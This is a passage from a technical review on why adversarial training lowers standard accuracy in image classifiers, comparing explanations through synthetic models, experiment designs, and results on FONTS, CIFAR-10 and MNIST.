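In simulations, Zhang and colleagues used 16 patches of 1,024 values each, between 2 and 22 training inputs, and signal-to-noise ratios from 0.16 to 16. The perturbation budget for each patch was 5% of the length of the signal. A line of constant $N \cdot \text{SNR}^2$, where $N$ is the number of training inputs, separated the settings with high standard accuracy from those with low accuracy, as the theorem predicts. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore takes four times as many training inputs to compensate. The signal patch has no noise, so the Bayes classifier is always right and every error comes from the limited sample or the training. The results cover only adversarially trained networks, so they do not show what accuracy standard training would have reached.

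Another simulation used two patches. With a perturbation budget of 2% of the signal's length, attention concentrated on the signal patch. At 10%, attention stayed almost even between the patches, but the network still fitted its training data. At 50%, the training loss did not fall. Zhang and colleagues link this failure to their theorem that no classifier is reliably robust once the budget reaches the full length of the signal, but the theorem does not cover a budget of half that length.

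A simple calculation suggests that the failure at a budget of 50% of the signal's length may come from the network never learning to attend to the signal, rather than from a conflict between the objectives. With even attention, the network adds up the evidence from all patches, and the attacker can perturb all of them. Perturbing two patches is then enough to reverse the answer at any budget above about 35%. A network that used only the signal patch could withstand budgets up to about 71%, which is half the distance between $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$.

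### Labels that depend on a few directions

In the models above, each signal has a fixed strength and points to one class. A *multi-index model* is more general: the expected label can be any function of a few directions in the input,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = g(u_1^\top x, \dots, u_k^\top x),$$

where $k$ is much smaller than the input dimension $d$. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, ask whether an $\ell_2$ attack makes other directions useful. For squared error, they prove that it does not if the label and the $k$ signal coordinates are jointly independent of all the other coordinates. Some function of the $k$ signal coordinates then has a robust error at least as low as that of any predictor in the class under consideration.

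The proof takes any predictor $f$ and averages its output over the non-signal coordinates, which gives a predictor $h$ that uses only the signal coordinates. Suppose the attacker moves the input only along the signal directions and chooses the move without looking at the other coordinates. Because the signal coordinates are independent of the others, the average output of $f$ after each such move equals the output of $h$. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error, so the error of $f$ under these attacks is at least as large as that of $h$. Moves in other directions don't change the output of $h$, so its robust error is no higher than that of $f$.

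Two predictors can use the same input directions but compute different functions. Suppose $y = x_1 + 0.5\sin(20x_1)$ and the attack budget is 0.2. The sine wave repeats every 0.31 units, so the attacker can always reach both its highest and its lowest point. A predictor that includes the wave and the plain predictor $x_1$ both use only the direction $x_1$, but the one with the wave has a larger worst-case error at every input. Dropping the wave therefore lowers the robust error, but it raises the standard squared error from 0 to about 0.125. In the linear regression of Javanmard and colleagues, shrinking the coefficients also raises the standard error without changing their direction.

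The independence assumption matters because another coordinate may contain a second copy of the signal. Let $y = x_1$, where $x_1$ is standard Gaussian, and let $x_2$ equal $x_1$ plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, predicting $x_1$ gives a robust squared error of 0.25, and no function of $x_1$ alone can get below about 0.2. The average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives 0.16, because the attacker has to divide its budget between two coordinates. The best robust predictor therefore uses $x_2$, which the Bayes predictor ignores. Here, predicting with the average instead of $x_1$ raises the standard squared error only from 0 to 0.0025.

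The theorem also requires the $\ell_2$ norm. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can favour some coordinates over others even when they are independent, as soft-thresholding does in the Gaussian mixture. This can turn the best predictor away from the signal directions.

If the assumptions hold, standard training can find the signal directions. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues propose training the first layer of a two-layer network in the standard way, then training only the second layer adversarially. Once the first layer has found the directions, the number of samples the second step needs does not depend on $d$.

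In an experiment on synthetic data, training the whole network adversarially from a random start gave a higher robust error than starting with directions from standard training. The inputs were 100-dimensional Gaussians with one signal direction, the perturbation budget was 1, and the label was a ReLU, hyperbolic tangent or quadratic function of the signal. Every step used new samples, so a small fixed training set cannot explain the higher error, and the theorem shows that the signal direction is sufficient. Most likely, adversarial training has difficulty finding that direction from a random start. The experiment measured only robust error, so it does not show whether standard accuracy suffers for the same reason.

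## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

A drop in standard accuracy after adversarial training is consistent with every explanation so far. To find the cause in a synthetic problem, a researcher can change one feature of the data, the model or the attack and measure the drop again. The explanations often imply different results for the same change.

### Predictions for single changes

The table gives the predicted drop in standard accuracy from adversarial training after each change. The predictions are for an $\ell_2$ attack, two equally common classes, and nuisance coordinates that are independent of the signal. They are also for unlimited data, except in the last column.

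| Change | Signal directions lose weight | Curved boundary or narrow regions | Model too restricted | Sample too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labelled samples | Stays positive | Stays positive | Stays positive | Shrinks to zero |
| Unlabelled data, with robust self-training | Stays positive | Stays positive | Stays positive | Shrinks |
| Equal noise variances | Disappears | Can remain | Can remain | Disappears in minimum-norm regression |
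| Gap of more than $2\varepsilon$ between classes | Disappears | Disappears | Can remain | Can remain |
| Richer model | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Can rise or fall |
| Random perturbations of the same length | Nearly disappears in high dimensions | Nearly disappears in high dimensions | Nearly disappears in high dimensions | Can remain |
| Attack only along signal directions | Remains | Remains | Remains | Can grow |
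| Attack only along nuisance directions | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Can become negative |

The table has no column for optimisation failure because this explanation makes no firm prediction for most of these changes. Comparing the training loss with that of a known robust classifier tests it more directly.

Some changes to an experiment cannot separate a given pair of explanations. Equalising the variances removes the accuracy loss whether it comes from reduced weight on signal directions or from minimum-norm regression with too few samples, so doing this on a small sample does little to show which is responsible. Adding samples while keeping the variances unequal does separate the two. A gap between the classes removes the conflict between the objectives, whether that conflict comes from unequal directions or from the shape of the boundary. A richer model may help either because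 it contains a better classifier or because it is easier to train.

Random perturbations are a useful test because they rarely point in the most damaging direction. In the Gaussian mixture with $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and noise variances of 1 and 0.01, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.203 lowers standard accuracy from 98.7% to 91.5% with unlimited data. Replacing the attack with Gaussian noise of the same root-mean-square length adds a variance of $\varepsilon^2/d = 0.0206$ to each of the two coordinates, and the best classifier for the noisy inputs has 97.4% standard accuracy. With 98 nuisance coordinates added, the same length spreads over 100 coordinates and accuracy returns to 98.7%. In the staircase problem, by contrast, random perturbations also raised the standard error on small samples. A drop in accuracy that persists under random perturbations therefore suggests that the limited sample is the cause.

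The direction of the attack can even decide the sign of the cost. Take the problem of Clarysse and colleagues, with one noiseless signal coordinate, 50 training inputs and 10,000 dimensions. By their formula, an attack of size 4.5 along the signal raises the standard error from 0.5% to 26.2%. If the attacker may instead perturb only the noise coordinates, by the same $\ell_2$ length, training maximises

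$$a\,\frac{r}{2} + b(\gamma - \varepsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{a}{b} = \frac{r/2}{\gamma-\varepsilon}.$$

As before, $a$ is the weight on the signal, $b$ is the length of the weights on the noise, $r$ is the distance between the classes, and $\gamma$ is the margin that the noise alone can provide. With $r = 12$ and $\gamma$ about 14.1, the ratio $a/b$ rises from 0.43 to 0.62, and the standard error falls below 0.01%. Both attacks are consistent and have the same length, but one makes the signal less useful for fitting the training set, while the other makes the noise less useful.

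### Letters with a known generating process

Gaussian coordinates make these calculations easy but look nothing like images. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Stutz (2022) describes an experiment on synthetic data that look more like real images, which he first published with Hein and Schiele in 2019. The dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter to make 112 versions per typeface, for a total of 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels.

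For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image: two for the shift, two for the shear, and one each for scale and rotation. The possible images therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values. Researchers call the set of all images that the process can generate the *data manifold*. An *on-manifold* attack changes the six numbers and produces another image of the same letter. A regular attack changes the pixels directly and may produce an image outside the manifold.

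The distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations differs from the one between signal and nuisance directions. A slightly rotated B stays on the manifold and is still a B, so the on-manifold attack in FONTS is consistent. The data distribution has no inputs off the manifold, so it does not define label probabilities there.

Stutz first checked where regular attacks land. For each attacked image, he searched over the six numbers for the closest image of the same letter and typeface. The search almost always returned the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Hein contributed an argument for why this happens. A well-trained classifier has a low loss at every nearby point of the manifold, so moving along the manifold hardly changes the loss. The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so it must be nearly perpendicular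 to the manifold.

He then trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five random initialisations for each sample size. Regular adversarial training used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, on pixels from 0 to 1, and perturbed half of the training images. On-manifold adversarial training chose the six numbers to maximise the loss. The two had opposite effects on standard error:

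- Regular adversarial training raised it. In a further test with a 13-layer residual network, adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the accuracy of standard training.
- On-manifold adversarial training lowered it, most of all when there were few training images.

The ratio of sample sizes is the most informative of these results. If adversarial training with $2N$ images always matched standard training with $N$, the gap between their error rates would shrink to zero as the data grew. For example, if the error of standard training fell as $1/\sqrt{N}$, adversarial training would have 1.41 times that error at every sample size. Its error would be 2.8% instead of 2%, and with 100 times as many images, 0.28% instead of 0.2%. This fits the small-sample explanation and suggests little or no conflict between the objectives on FONTS, but it extrapolates from one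 network and samples of up to roughly 100,000 images.

Stutz attributes the need for extra data to the network having to learn not only the letters but also how to respond to seemingly random patterns that ordinary images never contain. The staircase problem has the same structure, since the robust function must have flat steps at inputs that hardly ever occur.

Some gain from on-manifold training is to be expected, because the attack uses the true generating process to produce new, correctly labelled letters like those in the test set, and more training images would also lower the error. To separate the effect of extra data from that of choosing hard examples, Stutz included a baseline that transforms the images at random. On handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, worst-case transformations gave a clearer improvement than random ones, so choosing hard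 examples has some benefit beyond that of extra data.

The manifold of these other datasets is unknown, so Stutz approximated it with generative networks, one for each class. On-manifold training still helped on FONTS when a learned manifold replaced the true one. It helped less on digits and not at all on clothing, where the approximation was poor.

Stutz came close to a controlled test of consistency by replacing the separate generative networks with a single one for all classes, which let a perturbation turn one letter or digit into another. He also cut the on-manifold budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to prevent this, but the attack still crossed class boundaries too often. On both FONTS and digits, standard error was now slightly higher than after standard training. Staying on the manifold is therefore not enough for adversarial training to help, because the perturbed image must also keep its label.

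Stutz also concludes that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. For a fixed training method, adding data lowered the standard error and, except after adversarial training, barely changed the success rate of regular attacks. This shows that better accuracy doesn't make a network easier to attack, but it doesn't show that adversarial training avoids lowering accuracy. He rejects the synthetic task of Tsipras and colleagues because its attack changes the most probable label, but concedes that this objection depends on how one defines an adversarial example.

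The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the attacks differ in size as well as direction. In one of Stutz's illustrations, an on-manifold perturbation changes a pixel by 0.99, more than three times the regular budget. Second, FONTS has a known generating process but no simple formula for the Bayes classifier. An H turned on its side can look like an I with serifs, so the lowest possible error may not be exactly zero.

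### Later tests of the manifold account

Stutz (2019) has published the code and the letter images, so other researchers can rerun the experiment. Most later work applies the idea to new data, and much of it measures only robustness. One such study used a version of ImageNet in which a known generative network produces every picture. It found that combining on-manifold and regular adversarial training gave some robustness to both kinds of attack, and a reviewer for NeurIPS (2020) judged that it confirmed the earlier findings on natural images.

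*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) also uses a known generator and splits each attack into a part along the manifold and a part away from it. Most of the attack's power came from the part away from the manifold. Training on images with added Gaussian noise, which spreads the data into the space around the manifold, raised robust accuracy from 12.86% to 92.84% at an attack budget of 0.15. These results support Stutz's account that adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, but they are not evidence about the loss of standard accuracy.

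*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) agrees that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and treats this as a defect. It argues that on-manifold attacks are also powerful, and that including them might improve adversarial training.

*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) reports that perturbing pixels lowers standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. When its method perturbed only the internal code of a generative model, its standard accuracy was the highest of the augmentation methods compared and exceeded the 95.2% from normal training. However, the method also blends pairs of training images, which improves accuracy by itself, so the gain cannot be attributed to the direction of the attack alone.

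*Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) tests networks that recognise actions from the movement of body joints. Training on mixed clean and adversarial samples raised standard accuracy by 4, 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points on three networks. On two of them, on-manifold samples mainly improved accuracy and off-manifold samples mainly improved robustness, as Stutz's results suggest. On the third, however, on-manifold samples alone improved both, and adding off-manifold samples could make performance worse.

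### A factorial experiment

An experiment that varies several features together can show whether one cause depends on another. The design below is an illustration, not a published study. It hides the signal with a random rotation, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did.

Each input has 100 coordinates, three of which carry signal. In the linear version, the class centres in those three coordinates are $y\mu$ with $\mu = (1, 1, 1)$. In the alternating version, the first coordinate is different: the positive class is split equally between centres at $-3$ and $1$, and the negative class between centres at $-1$ and $3$. The other 97 coordinates are noise with variance 0.75. A random rotation then mixes all 100.

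| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Class boundary | Linear; alternating |
| Noise variances of the three signal coordinates | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75; or 0.3, 3, 3 |
| Training inputs | 100; 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 |
| $\ell_2$ budget, as a share of the length of $\mu$ | 0; 25%; 50%; 75% |

A budget of zero is standard training. The 64 combinations, with ten random seeds each, require 640 small training runs.

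The two sets of noise variances give the same Bayes accuracy in the linear version, 97.7%, because $\sum_i \mu_i^2/\sigma_i^2 = 4$ in both. A difference in accuracy cost therefore cannot come from one problem being harder than the other. With equal variances, the predicted cost in the limit of unlimited data is zero at all these budgets. With unequal variances, the formula $w = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$ gives these limits:

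| Budget as a share of signal length | Accuracy cost | Angle between the best robust direction and the Bayes direction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 points | 5° |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 17° |
| 75% | 6.5 points | 35° |

If the measured drop in accuracy approaches these values as the sample grows, and approaches zero when the variances are equal, the lost weight on signal directions explains it. If the drop appears with equal variances and a linear boundary but shrinks with more data, it comes from the limited sample. If it persists only with the alternating boundary, the cause could be the shape of the boundary, the model or the optimisation, and the test error alone isn't enough to tell which.

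Four measurements help separate the remaining possibilities. One is *excess error*, the model's standard error minus the Bayes classifier's on the same test inputs. With 100,000 test inputs, an error rate near 2.3% has a sampling uncertainty of about 0.05 points, so even the 0.2-point drop in standard accuracy is detectable.

The *angle* shows whether the model has found the signal. For a linear model, it is the angle between the learned weights and $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, not $\mu$. For a network, one can collect the gradients of its output at many test inputs, find the three directions in which they vary most, and measure the angle between these directions and the true signal space. An angle of 17° does not mean training failed if the best robust classifier has the same angle.

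*Margins by direction* show how a network uses the signal directions it has learned. Two networks may both use the three signal directions even if only one follows the alternating pattern. The margin along the first signal coordinate would distinguish them.

The last measurement compares the trained model's *robust training loss* with that of a known robust classifier on the same training set. In the linear version, the formula gives the known classifier up to its overall scale, which is fitted as a single parameter. If the trained model has a higher loss than the known classifier, then either training failed or the model cannot represent that classifier. Starting training from weights that reproduce the known classifier distinguishes the two. If the trained model has a lower loss but a higher standard error, the optimiser worked, and the problem is in the sample or the objective. For the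 alternating version, the reference can be a classifier that picks the nearest class centre, though it may not be the best one.

### Controls that change the answer

Adversarial training shrinks weights, so it partly replaces an explicit penalty on their size. It can therefore seem to improve accuracy when the standard model it is compared with has no tuned penalty. In the rough regression calculation with twice as many samples as coefficients, adversarial training multiplied the least-squares coefficients by 0.52 and cut the excess error from 1 to 0.50. But an ordinary penalty that multiplies them by 0.5 also gives 0.50, so adversarial training has no advantage over tuned standard training. With eleven times as many samples as coefficients, adversarial training does worse, with an excess error of 0.26 against 0.09 for the tuned standard model. The researcher should tune each method separately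 at every sample size, on validation data kept out of the final test.

Stutz trained his small networks for 20 passes through the data, with the same learning rate and weight penalty throughout. With batches of 100, this gives at most 60 updates for a sample of 250 images and 8,000 for a sample of 40,000. Some of the apparent effect of sample size may therefore come from longer training. Fixing the number of updates, or training until the loss stops falling, would separate the two effects.

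The stopping rule can differ between methods too. In another experiment, Stutz trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes. Shortly after pass 60, when the learning rate dropped, the robust loss began to rise on test images while it kept falling on training images. Researchers therefore often stop adversarial training early and keep the most robust version of the model. If they train the standard model to the end, the measured drop in standard accuracy depends partly on when each model stopped training. Using the same rule for both models, such as choosing the version with the lowest standard validation error, avoids this problem. Also reporting the drop for the most robust version shows how much the rule matters.

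A weak training attack can hide a drop in standard accuracy because it acts like a smaller budget. In the linear problem with unequal noise, an attack that reaches only half of its intended 50% budget would lower standard accuracy by 0.2 points instead of 2.3. A weak attack also distorts the comparison of training losses, since the attack on the linear reference classifier is exact and the one on the network is not. Before relying on the measured loss, researchers should check that more attack steps and random restarts barely change it.

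Random seeds matter because a single failed run can look like a drop in standard accuracy caused by adversarial training, as the MNIST result of Tsipras and colleagues did. Experiments should vary the training sample and the initial weights separately, and give both training methods the same samples. The spread across samples then shows how much the results depend on the inputs drawn, and the spread across initial weights shows how reliable the optimisation is.

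The attack budget needs a scale, and when the data are rotated, the choice of norm also matters. Rotation preserves $\ell_2$ lengths but can change $\ell_\infty$ lengths. If the signal lies along a single coordinate, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 can move an input 0.1 along it. After a random rotation in 100 dimensions, the same budget can move the input about 0.8 along the signal, because small changes in all 100 coordinates add up. Rotating the data while keeping the same $\ell_\infty$ budget could therefore unintentionally make the attack about eight times as strong.

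## How far the synthetic results hold for image data

Nobody knows the signal directions in photographs or can compute their Bayes classifier, so researchers can only compare trends, such as how the drop in standard accuracy changes with the attack budget or the sample size. A synthetic problem can show the same trend as image data for a different reason. A drop that grows with the budget, for instance, appears in the Gaussian mixture with unequal noise, in the disc, and in the small-sample problem of Clarysse and colleagues.

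### Bias and variance as a test of toy models

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the error on ordinary test images into bias and variance and checked whether simple models reproduce both curves, because a model is less likely to match two curves by chance than one.

Imagine running the same training method on many training sets of the same size. *Bias* is the error of the average prediction, and *variance* is the spread of the individual predictions around that average:

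$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y - f(x)\rVert_2^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert y - \bar f(x)\rVert_2^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x) - \bar f(x)\rVert_2^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ lists the predicted class probabilities, $\bar f(x)$ is their average over training sets, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. To estimate the variance, Yu and colleagues split the training set in half, trained a network on each half, and took half the squared distance between the two outputs. For example, if there are two classes and the networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the variance estimate is 0.16. Subtracting this from the average squared error of 0.26 gives a bias estimate of 0.10.

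There were two plausible guesses about the result. If adversarial training acts as a penalty on complexity, it should raise the bias and lower the variance. If it makes the class boundary more jagged, it should raise the variance. On images, Yu and colleagues found neither pattern. They found four regularities instead:

- The bias rises steadily with the attack budget.
- The variance rises and then falls.
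- The variance peaks near the budget at which the network stops fitting all the attacked training images. They place this point where the robust training error passes 2%.
- The bias is the larger part of the error.

These results held on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and on ten classes of ImageNet. They also held on CIFAR-10 when training stopped early. A newly collected set of CIFAR-10 test images gave similar curves, so the pattern is not specific to the usual test set.

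The table shows which simpler settings reproduce the first two regularities.

| Data and training | Bias rises steadily | Variance rises, then falls |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new Gaussian noise at every step | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise added once | Yes | No |
| Box data, 2 to 5 dimensions | Yes | No |
| Box data, 10 or more dimensions | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian mixture, logistic regression | Approximately | Yes |
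| Task of Tsipras and colleagues, logistic regression | Approximately | Yes |

The two noise experiments replace the attack with random perturbations. In randomised smoothing, which adds new noise at every step, all four regularities hold, so they do not depend on finding the worst perturbation. When each image gets its noise once, before training starts, the variance keeps rising, probably because the network can still fit the data by memorising a single noisy copy of each image, however strong the noise is. With new noise at every step, the network has to classify many points around each image, much as in adversarial training.

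The weakest noise in the randomised smoothing experiments had a standard deviation of 0.125 on pixels from 0 to 1. Over 3,072 values, that gives a typical length of about 6.9 before clipping, about four times the maximum for an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 8/255. The success of randomised smoothing therefore does not mean that random perturbations are as harmful as an attack of the same length.

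The box data test a common illustration of adversarial training, in which the boundary has to weave between small squares drawn around the training points. In two dimensions, the inputs fill a square except for a strip along the diagonal, and are labeled by which side of the strip they lie on. With 20 training points, the variance rose as the budget increased, over the whole range of budgets up to 0.5. Each new sample puts the squares in different places, so the boundary takes a different path. In 20 dimensions, where the label is the sign of the sum of the coordinates, the variance rose and then fell, as it does on images. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture is a poor guide to adversarial training.

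However, these two cases also differ in how strong the attack is. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift every coordinate, so a budget of 0.5 moves an input by up to 0.71 towards the boundary in two dimensions and by up to 2.24 in 20. The inputs are about equally spread out in that direction in both cases, so the attack is about three times as strong relative to the data in 20 dimensions. A larger budget might make the variance fall in two dimensions too.

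The Gaussian mixture has 100 dimensions, 100 training points and equal noise in every direction, and the attack is limited in $\ell_2$ norm. Logistic regression closely reproduces the image curves, except that the bias falls slightly before it rises. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the data. A linear classifier is already optimal for this mixture, so a small attack budget does not give the boundary a qualitatively wrong shape.

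This match is weaker evidence about the drop in standard accuracy than it looks, because the mixture reproduces the curves measured on images but not the drop they are supposed to explain. With equal noise and an $\ell_2$ attack, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that standard accuracy stays the same or rises with the budget. The bias still rises because, for logistic regression, Yu and colleagues measure it with the logistic loss, which depends on confidence as well as correctness. A large budget shrinks the weights and pulls every predicted probability towards 50%. This raises the loss on correct answers, for example from 0.01 at 99% confidence to 0.60 at 55%.

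The task of Tsipras and colleagues also passes, but in a version that nearly removes its central property, that the strong feature is more robust than the weak ones. Yu and colleagues use 99 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1, and an $\ell_2$ attack, while the original theorem concerns $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Cancelling the means of all the weak features takes an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.995, and cancelling the strong feature takes one of length 1. Because the strong feature is hardly more robust than the weak ones as a group, this version does not test whether networks give up fragile features for robust ones.

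The test can therefore provide evidence against a toy model, but passing it does not identify a cause. The large bias is more informative, because a boundary that changes erratically from one training set to the next would lower accuracy mostly through variance. A conflict between the objectives produces bias, but so does a small training set if training makes the same mistake on nearly every such set. In the staircase problem, for instance, the adversarially trained spline stays flat beyond the last stair in the training set, whichever stairs the set contains.

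Yu and colleagues also tested what reduces the bias on CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled images to adversarial training reduced both bias and variance, and starting from an adversarially pre-trained network mainly reduced the bias. Extra data cannot remove bias caused by a conflict between the objectives, so at least part of the bias has another cause. Widening the network beyond a certain point hardly reduced the bias, which suggests that too little width is not the main problem, at least for networks that are already wide.

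### More labelled images

Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. In most cases the adversarially trained networks fitted more than 98% of their attacked training images, so they were large enough for the task. The gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training shrank as the sample grew. Extrapolating from this trend, they expect more data to eliminate the gap.

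The trend supports the small-sample explanation, but extrapolating it is risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is $2 + 300/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, so that 2 points remain with unlimited data. The gap then falls from 10.5 points at 1,250 images to 3.3 at 50,000. A power law that shrinks to zero can pass through the same two values and differ from the first curve by only about half a point between them. With two training runs for most sample sizes, as in this experiment, the curves would be hard to tell apart. But at five million images, the first curve gives a gap of 2.1 points and the power law gives 0.8.

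Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks raises standard accuracy when the training set is small and lowers it when the set is large. The same trend appears under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the gains are clearest on MNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend. Both trends also occur in synthetic problems, the first in linear regression and the second in the staircase problem.

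On CIFAR-10, the two sets of results may come from different parts of one curve. According to an appendix to the 2019 paper, the adversarially trained network can be slightly more accurate than the standard one when there are only about 100 training images. Raghunathan and colleagues left samples this small out of their plots because all the networks did badly on them. As the training set grows, adversarial training might therefore first raise accuracy slightly, and then lower it by an amount that rises to a peak and shrinks again.

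Network size may matter too. At a budget of 8/255 on the full training set, adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of the network that Tsipras and colleagues used by 12.6 points, from 92.2% to 79.6%. The much wider network in the CIFAR-10 table at the start lost 7.9 points. A small network may run out of capacity as the number of attacked images grows, so more data could increase its loss of accuracy while reducing a larger network's. These experiments don't test this directly, because neither team varied network size and sample size together.

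On MNIST, the two groups disagree even about results from the full training set. Standard accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.4% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, which Raghunathan and colleagues traced to poor convergence. The drop disappeared with Xavier initialisation, which matches the scale of the starting weights to the size of each layer.

Another result in the appendix of Tsipras and colleagues supports this diagnosis. On MNIST, training on attacked images alone gave 97.4% standard accuracy and 89.9% robust accuracy. When half of each training batch consisted of unperturbed images, the figures were 99.2% and 89.5%, so nearly all of the drop in standard accuracy was unnecessary for that level of robustness. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the same mixing recovered 5.2 of the 12.6 points of standard accuracy lost but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points, which looks much more like a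 real trade-off.

MNIST seems to behave like the staircase problem with slope zero, where the robust function is also the simple one. In the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the standard error on MNIST most when the sample was small, and the errors of adversarial and standard training converged as the sample grew. CIFAR-10 behaves more like the staircase with slope one.

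### Unlabelled images

Robust self-training is a more specific test of the small-sample explanation, because the linear theory shows why unlabelled images should help. In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set. They used the same wide network for every method and an attack budget of 8/255.

| Method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
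|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust consistency training | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Robust self-training raises standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. This is 4.6 points below standard self-training, which is the fairer comparison because both methods use the extra images. The gap to standard training, which does not use them, is 3.4 points. On the fairer comparison, the loss in standard accuracy falls from 7.9 to 4.6 points, or by about 40%.

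The last row of the table, robust consistency training, is the best evidence for the mechanism. This method also uses the unlabelled images, but it only requires the network to give the same answer before and after an attack, not to match the standard model's predictions. Its standard accuracy is even lower than that of ordinary adversarial training. This agrees with the linear analysis, where requiring the right invariances can raise the standard error, and keeping predictions close to the standard model's prevents this.

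Errors in the predicted labels are unlikely to explain the remaining 4.6 points, since standard self-training also relies on predicted labels and still reaches 96.4%. The gap could arise because neural networks and photographs do not meet the assumptions of the linear theorem, or because the objectives really conflict.

These images are also an unusually good supplement because they come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10. Extra images that closely resemble the test set can raise the accuracy of any model trained on them, whether or not they reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The same problem arises with generated images if the generator produces near copies of test images. In either case, a fair comparison requires training the standard model on the same extra images.

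If a robust model in Bunzel's leaderboard comparison had extra training data and its standard counterpart did not, adversarial training probably lowered accuracy by more than the published gap. Even without correcting for this, the smallest gap among the CIFAR-10 models was 2.18 points.

Adversarial training with some perturbations of photographs does not lower standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of their width. Standard accuracy was 94.6% with standard training and 95.0% when training used the worst of ten such transformations. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. A camera could plausibly have taken the transformed pictures, so the result agrees with what Stutz found for on-manifold changes to letters. However, choosing the worst transformation had no advantage over using random ones, which gave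 95.1%.

### Images close to the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, study which training images are responsible for the drop in standard accuracy. They look at images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget, or 0.8/255. Some earlier methods give these *boundary samples* more weight in adversarial training, while others give them less weight or smaller perturbations.

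Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reduced the perturbation of the boundary samples, either to the 0.8/255 threshold or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitably reduced perturbation improved standard accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of the other images instead made the network much less robust. They conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary samples complicate the boundary without making the network more robust, and they consider this a major cause of the drop in standard accuracy.

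The result fits the account of Altinisik and colleagues, who attribute the drop in standard accuracy to perturbing misclassified inputs. Suppose an image lies 0.5 pixel steps from the boundary. A full attack with a budget of 8 can move it 7.5 steps into the other class, and fitting the attacked copy means moving the boundary at least that far. With a budget of 0.8, the attack moves the image only 0.3 steps past the boundary. Altinisik and colleagues shrink the correction for images on the wrong side, and Wang and colleagues do so for images barely on the right side.

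The pattern in this experiment can also appear when accuracy and robustness conflict, so it does not show that they are compatible. In the disc problem, the Bayes boundary has 3.7 points higher standard accuracy than the most robust boundary, and only 0.8 points lower robust accuracy. A researcher who measured such a small difference in a neural network might call robustness unchanged. The experiment therefore supports the claim that adversarial training moves some boundaries in ways that greatly reduce standard accuracy for little gain in robust accuracy, but it leaves open whether this is due to a conflict between the objectives or to the limited sample.

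The full training method of Wang and colleagues uses the smaller perturbations and also mixes attacked versions of two augmented copies of an image, training the network to give the mixture a correspondingly mixed prediction. Both changes could improve accuracy, so the full method's results are weaker evidence about the cause than the experiment on boundary samples alone.

### Hard examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, sort images by how often the network gets them wrong during training, instead of by their distance from the boundary. The hardest images include unusual members of a class and mislabeled images. They argue that an attack makes hard images much harder to learn and easy images only slightly harder.

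The proof is for a linear classifier with a logistic output, where a hard example is one close to the decision boundary. An example's effect on the weights during training is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, apart from a factor for the size of the input. Suppose a hard example has a score of 0.5, an easy one has a score of 4, and the attack lowers both scores by 1. The wrong-class probability rises from 0.38 to 0.62 for the hard example and from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy one. The attack therefore adds much more to the hard example's effect on the weights than to the easy one's.

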